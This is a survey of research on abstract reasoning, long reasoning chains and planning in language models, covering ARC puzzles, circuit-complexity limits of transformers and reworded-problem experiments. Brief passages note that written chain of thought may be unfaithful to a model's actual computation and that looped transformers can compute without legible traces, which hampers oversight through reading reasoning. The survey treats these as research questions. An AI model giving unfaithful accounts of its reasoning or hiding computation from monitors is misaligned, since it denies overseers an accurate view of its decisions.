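# Abstract reasoning, long chains of reasoning and adaptive planning in AI systems

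## What abstraction, long reasoning and planning mean, and how AI systems attempt them

In AI research, abstract reasoning means finding a rule or concept that holds across cases whose surface details differ, then applying it to a new case. Researchers usually study it together with three related abilities: carrying a calculation or argument through many steps, changing a plan when events depart from it, and explaining afterwards how an answer was reached. Most current work concerns large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers dispute whether, and how far, these systems reason, partly because the terms have no settled meaning. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) points out that researchers don't agree on what the term in its title means or on what evidence would show whether a model is one.

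### A puzzle game without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, describes a set of games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules, including what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

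In an invented game of this kind, pressing a key slides a red block until it hits a wall, and the first level ends when the block lands on a hollow square. A player who works out these rules has found an abstraction that still applies on the second level, where the walls are in different places and a memorized "right, down, right" no longer works. The second level takes fourteen slides. Working out where the block will stop after each one is a chain of reasoning, and a mistake at the fifth makes the remaining nine wrong. Then a yellow wall vanishes after the block has hit it twice. The player's route depended on that wall, so she has to revise both her rules and her route, which is adaptive planning. If she later says she went left on the sixth slide to remove the yellow wall, her explanation is faithful if that aim produced the move, and unfaithful if she hit the key by accident and made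 up the reason.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). A player who already has the route needs only execution. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, separates discovery in a similar way by testing a model both with and without the rules supplied. A model that fails only without the rules probably has trouble finding the abstraction, since it can evidently use the rules once it has them.

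François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, also cares how quickly the player learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience, and treats skill itself as only the output of intelligence. By this definition, a player who wins after ten thousand random key presses has shown very little intelligence, so the ARC games count actions.

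### How a language model produces an answer

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed number of layers, which combine information from different places in the text, and the network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The model can use only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window.

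The fixed number of layers matters for long problems because a model that must answer immediately has to do every step in a single pass. Fourteen slides of the block, for example, require fourteen calculations, each depending on the one before. Researchers call such unwritten steps latent reasoning, and theorists have proved limits on how much of it a model can do in one pass. A model can get around these limits by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate working before its answer. It writes down the block's position after the first slide, and the next pass can start from there.

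Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately repetitive task to measure the difference that written reasoning makes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked for a running total as the words came in. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could not complete even four steps in one turn. R1, the version that reasons in writing first, completed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

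Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that chain of thought improves accuracy, but warns that the text need not be faithful to what happens inside the model. The same article describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra passes through the network, regardless of what the tokens mean.

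At first users had to ask for the working, with a phrase such as "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to produce it unasked, and these are the reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the training program samples 16 answers from the model. It checks each final result by rule, comparing a number with the known solution or running submitted code against tests, and adds a reward for putting the working in the required format. It then scores each answer against its own group:

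advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If we ignore the format reward and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the network to make the right answers more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce, so the method depends on the model already succeeding sometimes.

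During this training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives, though no one had shown it worked examples of doing so. The reward depends on the final answer and the layout, not on whether the model gives an honest account of how it reached the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models a reason to give such an account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard name for the approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works most easily in mathematics and programming, where a machine can verify the result.

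A working system usually contains more than the model. Tools are ordinary programs the model can call, such as a calculator or Lean, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The harness is the program around the model that gives it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. *VISTA* (2026) is a harness for games like the one above. Its prompt gives the model a human-written procedure for adaptive planning, which is to state before each move what it expects to see, list every visible change afterwards, and keep its understanding of the game in a file that it can revise.

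Such help can decide the outcome. On one ARC game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a specially engineered harness, while on another it scored 0.0% both ways. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports accuracies of 76–94% with tools and 17–42% with chain of thought alone on a test called PermutationProbe. But techniques can move from the harness into the model. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, chain of thought began as outside researchers' wrapper around GPT-3, years before OpenAI trained it into o1. A claim that an AI system can or cannot plan therefore has to specify which combination of model, harness and tools it covers.

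### Four claims inside "AI cannot reason"

A critic who writes that AI cannot reason may be making any of four claims, each of which calls for different evidence: that no machine of this sort could reason even in principle, that the transformer design rules it out, that the model under test has not learned to reason, or that it has learned to but does so unreliably or at great expense.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues in principle that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what a transformer computes. Test scores cannot settle this, because the mismatch would remain even if a model solved every problem it was given. The argument depends instead on whether the definitions are good ones and whether they would also disqualify people. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a softer position. It accepts that picking the word that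 best continues a text is a kind of inference, but denies that this amounts to understanding.

A claim that the transformer architecture cannot do a task needs a proof, or at least a failure that persists however developers train the model. Failures only make such a claim more plausible, and a single transformer that succeeds refutes it. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that on tasks that require tracking a changing state, unaided accuracy drops below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps, and that further training on worked solutions of the best length adds less than three percentage points. The paper takes this as support for an architectural ceiling. That conclusion seems premature, because developers could try many other kinds of training, and GPT-5 kept a running total for over 2,100 steps. Keeping a running total is a different task, so the results do not contradict each other outright,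 but any ceiling must depend heavily on the task.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), Gaël Gendron and colleagues found that the models they tested did badly at inferring patterns from a few examples. They hypothesised that current models of this type "lack fundamental properties" needed for abstract reasoning. The poor scores alone support only the narrower conclusion that these models, tested in this way, had not learned the task.

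Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on LLaMA2-7b, a small open model, which also did poorly. It scored 26.4% on a text puzzle about which objects switch on a light, where guessing would give 33.3%. They then retrained only the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and kept every later layer frozen. Accuracy on some of the tasks became nearly perfect, so the frozen layers could evidently already do the rest of the processing those tasks needed.

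It is less clear how abstract that machinery was. Practice on one type of puzzle helped the model learn related types from fewer examples, but it helped almost as much when the researchers had shuffled the practice answers at random. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from familiarity with the puzzles' vocabulary rather than their logic. Yun and colleagues also question whether instant transfer is the right standard. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a thermostat is so simple that an engineer can rewire it to control a water tank or a train, while richer systems fit their surroundings closely and need time to adapt to new ones.

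Small error rates can make a model unreliable over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* (its step accuracy), its errors are independent and it never corrects itself, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length as the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which under these assumptions is about ln *s* ÷ ln *p*. (The similar term "time horizon" refers to the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.) For a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon length of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. A model that fails at step 100 may therefore still know the procedure. Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that real models break these assumptions, since step accuracy falls as a task goes on, but a late failure still doesn't prove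 that a model doesn't know the method. To test for unreliability, researchers need repeated attempts, close variants of the same problem and a record of the resources each success required.

### Best performance, typical performance and contamination

Repeated attempts also show how much a model's best performance can differ from its typical one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They had at least one success in every family, but their average fell to 85.8% when every attempt in a family had to succeed. That lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a model, while a single success in a family is evidence that the ability exists at all. The exam includes only questions that at least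 one model in a trial panel got wrong, so these are not failure rates for simple questions in general. Most of the remaining errors, 73%, were in visual perception.

Contamination distorts scores in the other direction. If test problems, or close variants of them, were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee's team at Apple, gives this as a reason for using adjustable puzzles instead of standard mathematics and coding tests. A private test set only partly solves this problem. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the prompt contained bare integers and did not name the test. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material, but not that it had seen the private answers.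 The foundation suspects that a developer, perhaps without aiming at the test, trains on so many generated puzzles of the same kind that few private ones are really new.

### Two readings of success

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval". In his view, they have absorbed a vast number of written solutions, and producing a chain of thought makes a suitable continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Both men accept the models' achievements. Kambhampati spoke of "wondrous times" when an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. They disagree about how the model produced that result, and therefore about what to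 expect when models face unfamiliar problems.

If models succeed by matching patterns in familiar material, they should be more accurate on problems that resemble that material. They should do worse when obfuscation replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary strings but keeps its structure, when the format is unusual, or when the problem needs a longer chain of reasoning than the training examples did. If models have learned general methods of solving problems, they should do about as well on the obfuscated version as on the original, make more errors as problems get inherently harder, and be able to apply their skill in fields they weren't trained in.

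Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues reported the pattern-matching result in 2025. According to Sean Goedecke's summary of their study, performance dropped when the required reasoning was even slightly longer than in training, and adding a meaningless token caused many more mistakes. Goedecke doubts that a toy model supports conclusions about full-sized ones, which is a serious objection. A reporter for The Decoder tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the study's example question, whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Both answered correctly, though one easy question is weak evidence.

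Another difficulty is that people match patterns too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver must say where Chicago is now. Another version replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer is the same, but people did worse with nearby objects such as paintings than with distant cities. People averaged 71% over the whole set, and their errors resembled those of the models. GPT-5.2 reached 87%, but its errors were less like people's. Because someone can know a rule and still misapply it, Studdiford and Lupyan also altered activity inside the models. They found both abstract and content-sensitive neurons, and the content-sensitive ones contributed most to the human-like answers. A drop in accuracy after a change of wording is therefore weak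 evidence that a system does not reason, unless people's accuracy stays steady after the same change.

The ARC Prize Foundation takes a position between the two readings. It holds that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new tasks, but that this ability is still limited to fields where the model has broad knowledge and answers can be checked exactly during training. If so, a model should do well in those fields even on problems that experts find hard, but do badly in other fields on problems that most people find easy.

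## Mathematical proofs about what transformers can compute

A transformer is a mathematical object, so theorists can use proofs to test the claim that its design rules out some kinds of reasoning. Most of these proofs concern a single pass through the network, in which the model reads its input and has to answer at once.

In a single forward pass, each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, but it can't use a result that it is still computing. A step that depends on another step's result therefore has to happen in a later layer, and a model has the same number of layers for a ten-word question as for a hundred-page one.

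### Shuffling five cups

The standard example is applying a long list of permutations, or rearrangements, to five objects. Take five cups in the order ABCDE. The instruction "swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "swap the second and third" then gives BCADE. In the opposite order, the same two instructions give CABDE. The result therefore depends on the order of the instructions as well as how often each appears. The obvious method is to apply them one at a time, so a list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before.

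A cleverer method takes far fewer steps. Any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one. For example, the two swaps above have the same effect as "move the first cup to third place". Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a modest table can hold the result of every pair. Combining all neighbouring pairs at once turns 1,024 instructions into 512, the next round leaves 256, and after ten rounds one instruction remains. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network that works this way with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers if the list is long enough. The list may have to be very long, though, since a million instructions need only 20 rounds and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers.

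Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem is this hard. With four or fewer, the calculation splits into a few stages in which order does not matter, so counting is enough to solve the problem.

### Circuits and an unproven conjecture

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to study questions such as whether an even cleverer method could do the job in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines some ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results.

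TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input (as its square or cube, for example). Majority gates let the circuits count, and so do a good deal of arithmetic, including multiplying long numbers. The class NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is the depth that the method of combining pairs needs.

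A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and its arithmetic precision, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits per number. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest operation to replace is attention's averaging over many tokens, which requires majority gates. Since the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

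Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and tracking five cups as they are shuffled is among the hardest problems in NC1. If a transformer could do this in one pass for lists of shuffles of every length, the two classes would be identical. Most specialists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that transformers cannot compose permutations in one pass therefore depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and it concerns lists of unlimited length.

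The limit holds without any unproven assumption for a weaker model of the transformer. If a transformer's precision stays fixed as the input grows, it falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compose permutations of five objects. Theorists usually prefer the model in which precision grows with the input, because a transformer with fixed precision can't spread its attention evenly over a very long input.

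### What written steps add

A model that can write intermediate tokens and read them back makes more passes as it writes more tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power this adds.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
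| about log *n* | 10 | only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| about *n* | 1,000 | anything a finite-state machine can, including shuffling five cups |
| about *n*² | 1,000,000 | among other things, whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in *n* | varies | exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (the class P) |

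A few written steps hardly help. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps was useful, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, standard transformers with that many steps can still only solve problems in TC0. With a linear number of steps, the model can write down the order of the cups after each instruction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that this works even at fixed precision, where one pass provably fails, so in that setting the advantage of writing steps doesn't depend on any conjecture.

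In the proof for longer chains, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each generated token records one step of the machine. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the symbol under the head from the tokens it has generated. It adds up all the past moves to find where the head is, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

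Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs an idealized form of attention and two small changes to the usual transformer design. Later work removed some of the idealization. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write. Long chains still take a lot of computation, because a million written steps require a million passes through a large network. Merrill and Sabharwal think that long polynomial chains are probably impractical.

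A transformer can also take more sequential steps without writing them out. A looped transformer feeds the output of its layers back into the same layers, any number of times, before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such a model can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of rounds, and can do strictly more when the number of rounds is logarithmic. This hidden computation worries people who hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning, so Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of the longest run of computation that never passes through anything a person can read.

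### Looking up John's mother

The circuit results don't specify the length at which a given transformer will start to fail. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) derives a bound with definite numbers, but only for a single layer. In the paper's task, the model receives a list of the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* women, and must name the profession of John's mother. This requires composing two functions, mother-of and profession-of.

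The proof involves three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but may not talk to each other. Grace only has to name John's mother. Faye doesn't know which woman Xavier will need, so she has to send him the entire list of professions. If there are *n* women and *n* possible professions, there are *n*ⁿ possible lists, and it takes *n* log₂ *n* bits to specify the right one. With any fewer, at least two lists would produce the same message, and Xavier would sometimes have to guess.

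One layer of attention is in the same position. Its output at the word "John" is a weighted average over the prompt, so Faye's whole part of the prompt contributes only a few sums. A layer has several attention heads, which each compute such an average independently. If there are *H* heads, each producing *d* numbers with *p* bits of precision, Faye's message is *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits long. So if *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log₂ *n*, the layer must make mistakes, and over random lists and questions

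probability of error ≥ (*n* log₂ *n* − *H*(*d* + 1)*p*) ÷ (3*n* log₂ *n*)

GPT-3 had 96 heads per layer, each producing 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the message is 198,144 bits long, and the bound applies once the prompt covers slightly more than 14,000 people. With 30,000 people, a single layer of that size would get at least 18% of the questions wrong.

This result has little bearing on GPT-3, which could use one layer to find the mother and another to find her profession. Peng and colleagues accept that the argument breaks down for several layers. They also note that it applies to a plain lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?" after a list of birthplaces, if the answer has to appear at the last word of the question. In a single layer, the model's representation of that last word does not yet include Einstein's name. The theorem therefore reflects the limits of a single layer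 more than any difficulty specific to composition.

A later paper, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), extends the method to deeper networks by treating each layer as one round of messages. It proves that composing *L* functions in sequence is hard for a transformer with *L* layers, unless the network gets wider as the input grows. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

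Peng and colleagues also proved that, to compose longer chains of functions, a single layer with chain of thought needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as √(*n* ÷ *Hdp*). With the constant in their proof and GPT-3's dimensions, this bound exceeds one step only once the lists have about two billion entries.

Their remaining theorem covers any fixed number of layers. It concerns problems such as derivability, the problem of deciding whether any sequence of legal moves leads from one of the given starting points to one of the given goals. This is close to the basic question of planning. A transformer cannot solve it in one pass for inputs of every size unless the memory-limited classes L and NL are equal, which most specialists think is false. Peng and colleagues suggest that results of this kind explain much of why language models fail at logic puzzles and long multiplication,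 but the explanation doesn't work for multiplication. Although evaluating an arbitrary circuit is very hard for a transformer, multiplication is one particular circuit problem that lies inside TC0.

### Whether training finds the solution

All these results concern whether suitable weights exist, meaning the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Theorists choose the weights by hand in their constructions, and training may never find them. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) address this in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* by asking whether a transformer trained on short plans will judge longer ones correctly. In this modest planning task, the model reads a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal, and decides whether the plan works.

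*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) identifies tasks that a transformer can learn from short examples and then perform at any length, under an idealized account of training. These are roughly the tasks that a program can solve by counting. Checking whether the two halves of a long text are identical is not one of them, because a transformer that generalizes in this way can carry only a little information from the first half to the second.

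Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can learn to verify plans of any length in domains they call well-formed, where an action can add only what is absent and remove only what is present. Many classical planning tests are of this kind. The proof also covers domains where actions never undo anything, and with an extension of their framework, the result holds even when longer plans involve objects that did not appear in training. To see why well-formed domains are easier, suppose each action either adds a coloured ball to a bag or removes every ball of one colour. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already in the bag or removing one that isn't, additions and removals of red must alternate, so a transformer can determine whether the bag contains red by comparing the number of each.

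Counting fails when actions can be redundant. After "add red, add red, remove red", counting gives one red ball, but the bag has none because the second addition had no effect. The model instead has to find the last action that affected red. Actions whose effects depend on the situation cause a different difficulty. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a button switches a light on if it was off and off if it was on, so the model has to determine whether the number of presses was odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some domains of both kinds fall outside the framework.

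Yet a transformer can do both of these tasks in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a proof that a simple type of transformer can recognize the "last relevant action" pattern, and Peng and colleagues cite transformers that tell odd from even reliably at every practical length. Weights that solve these tasks therefore exist, but transformers trained on short examples tend not to generalize to long ones. Sarrof and colleagues prove their positive results for an idealized learner, but the expectation that transformers will fail on tasks outside the framework comes from experiments. Checking a plan is also easier than finding one. A model that wrote down the contents of the bag after each action wouldn't need to count.

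### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon*, by Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu, attempts to go from theory to a specific limit on the number of steps for models that write out their reasoning. Its main test, PermutationProbe, gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items to turn into a target list by swapping neighbouring items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Across twelve models released in 2024 and 2025, from the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B to OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 steps.

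These measurements tell us something about the models, but the theory adds less than it seems to. Guo, Wu and Yiu assume that the chance of an error at step *d* starts at a base rate and rises steadily:

error at step *d* = ε₀ + (γ ÷ *L*) × *d*

Here *L* is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier work. For GPT-4o the base rate ε₀ is 2% and γ ÷ *L* is 0.001, which puts the 50% point at 22.3 steps. But both values came from fitting the same accuracy curve that the formula is supposed to explain, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. A constant error rate of 2% would already put the 50% point at about 35 steps. Experiments on longer puzzles give better evidence on how errors compound. The formula also bounds the chance of an error-free chain, whereas the experiment graded only whether the swaps produced the target. A model that corrects its own errors can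 therefore pass the test more often than the formula's limit allows.

The paper also derives a limit on how much information attention can carry. It roughly estimates that one layer of GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, which is equivalent to 18,425 bits. Specifying the order of 16 items takes only about 44 bits, so the limit is hundreds of times too loose to cause the failures. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge this and propose instead that attention becomes more diffuse as the text grows. The diffusion they measured accounts for roughly 11% of the rise in error that their formula needs, and they did not measure the process they attribute the rest to. They describe the link between their capacity theorem and their error model as "mechanistic" rather than "deductive".

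Guo's doctoral thesis of May 2026, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes much stronger claims. It describes a ceiling that depends only on the network's number of layers and width, and that "no amount of training" can change. The conference paper doesn't support this. Its training experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters and 5,000 worked solutions. Its formula relating the horizon to width rests on four models, and a formula based on total size fits them at least as well. o3-mini also had a longer horizon than the larger o3, which the paper attributes to how the models reason. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their true horizons may be longer.

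The thesis's claim is also hard to reconcile with the theorems on written steps. For a list of fixed size, a transformer with suitable weights can write down the new order after every swap without error, however many swaps there are. If real models go wrong after 20 or 30 swaps, the cause is more likely to be what they have learned, or how reliably they carry it out, than a limit on what the architecture can express.

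The paper's summary for lay readers says that on such tasks more thinking "backfires". The evidence for this is weak, because harder puzzles lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. When Guo, Wu and Yiu encouraged the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. If longer reasoning itself caused the mistakes, accuracy should have fallen, unless the models didn't actually reason for longer.

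The comparison with tools (76–94% against 17–42%) also needs care, because it covers only puzzles deeper than 20 swaps and the tool was an exact solver. The model only had to pass on the puzzle and copy out the result, and its remaining errors came from formatting and transcription. As the paper acknowledges, this shows the most that delegation could gain. It also doesn't separate failures to keep track of the list from failures to find the right swaps.

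Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) describe a fairer test in *Reasoning · Tool Use · Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, in which models have to write their own programs. The task is to recover the next term of a hidden pattern from the terms revealed so far, and a fast method exists at every step. Without tools, small models' accuracy soon collapsed as the problem got deeper, and the best models' accuracy also declined. When the models could write, run and revise code, even small ones stayed accurate over long sequences and came close to the best. The model still has to understand the problem well enough to program a solution, but the computer carries out the long chain of steps. For the five cups, a few lines of Python can work through a million instructions in order, and neither the model's number of layers nor its accuracy at each step limits how far the program can go.

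## Experiments on finding a rule: reworded problems and grid puzzles

The theorems don't show what a particular model has learned from training. Researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule or only familiar examples of it by keeping a problem's rule the same and changing the names, the numbers, the wording, or the format (text or picture).

### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

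GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Being public makes it convenient for testing, but also means its problems can easily end up in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. In another version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

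| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Llama3-8B. Most of the other small models lost several points, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The irrelevant clause sharply lowered the score of every model in the table. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, to the prompt didn't help several of the models, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

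The smaller drops may be partly noise. If a model gets 87 of 100 problems right, the standard error of its score is √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100), or about 3.4 percentage points, and writing 50 versions of each problem doesn't make the original sample any larger. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with public weights, and analysed the answers with a model that gives each template its own baseline:

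log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of rewording

Rewording had a statistically significant effect for only eight of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also found that the reworded problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep them in the same range. After adjusting for this, the effect was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four alternative prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution.

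The evidence that language models fail when a problem's names and numbers are changed was never strong, and there was hardly any for the best models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under a test that other researchers prefer. This doesn't prove that there is no effect, and 100 templates is a small sample.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding an irrelevant clause, and GPT-4o's loss of about 32 points is far too large to be chance. It shows that the models of 2024 were easy to distract. It's less clear that distraction reveals a lack of reasoning, because nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a reader who relies on that convention might subtract the small kiwis too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they give no measurement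 to support this.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Accuracy varied much more on a shorter problem, which asks how many sisters each of Alice's brothers has if, for example, she has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is always Alice's number of sisters plus one, because Alice is also their sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the two numbers, kept both at seven or below, and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o answered 59% correctly, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Every other conventional model in the comparison stayed below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

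As controls, the researchers asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are altogether. The last question has the same answer as the original. Models that had failed on the original did well on these controls, and the swings mostly disappeared. The models could therefore parse the numbers, add one and recognize that Alice is a girl, but they had trouble combining these steps from the brother's point of view.

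Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly all versions of it but did badly on a close variant that mentions both Alice and a brother called Bob. The researchers suspected contamination. To see whether it could produce this pattern, they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still failed on the Alice and Bob problem. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, although the problem had little time to get into Claude's training data in the month between its publication and Claude's release.

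Reasoning models did better, but not reliably. In another variant, male and female friends replace the brothers and sisters. DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of these problems, but 97% of those on MATH-500, a standard test with much harder questions. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1 scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this variant and two harder ones. One of the paper's figures describes their swings as weak, but the introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong swings.

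Nezhurina and colleagues add that they cannot rule out contamination for OpenAI's models. That is true, but it makes their argument hard to test. If failures count as evidence of poor generalization and successes may always be due to contamination, no score could count in favour of a model whose training data is private. The researchers also acknowledge that they used only a handful of problem templates.

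The paper appeared in January 2026, but its strongest models date from late 2024 and early 2025. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 exam were much more consistent across families of related questions. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but the best systems' scores probably now rarely swing from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

### The same test in words and in pictures

Changing a problem from text to images alters its surface more than rewording it does. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three psychological tests for a benchmark called NeuroCognition and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

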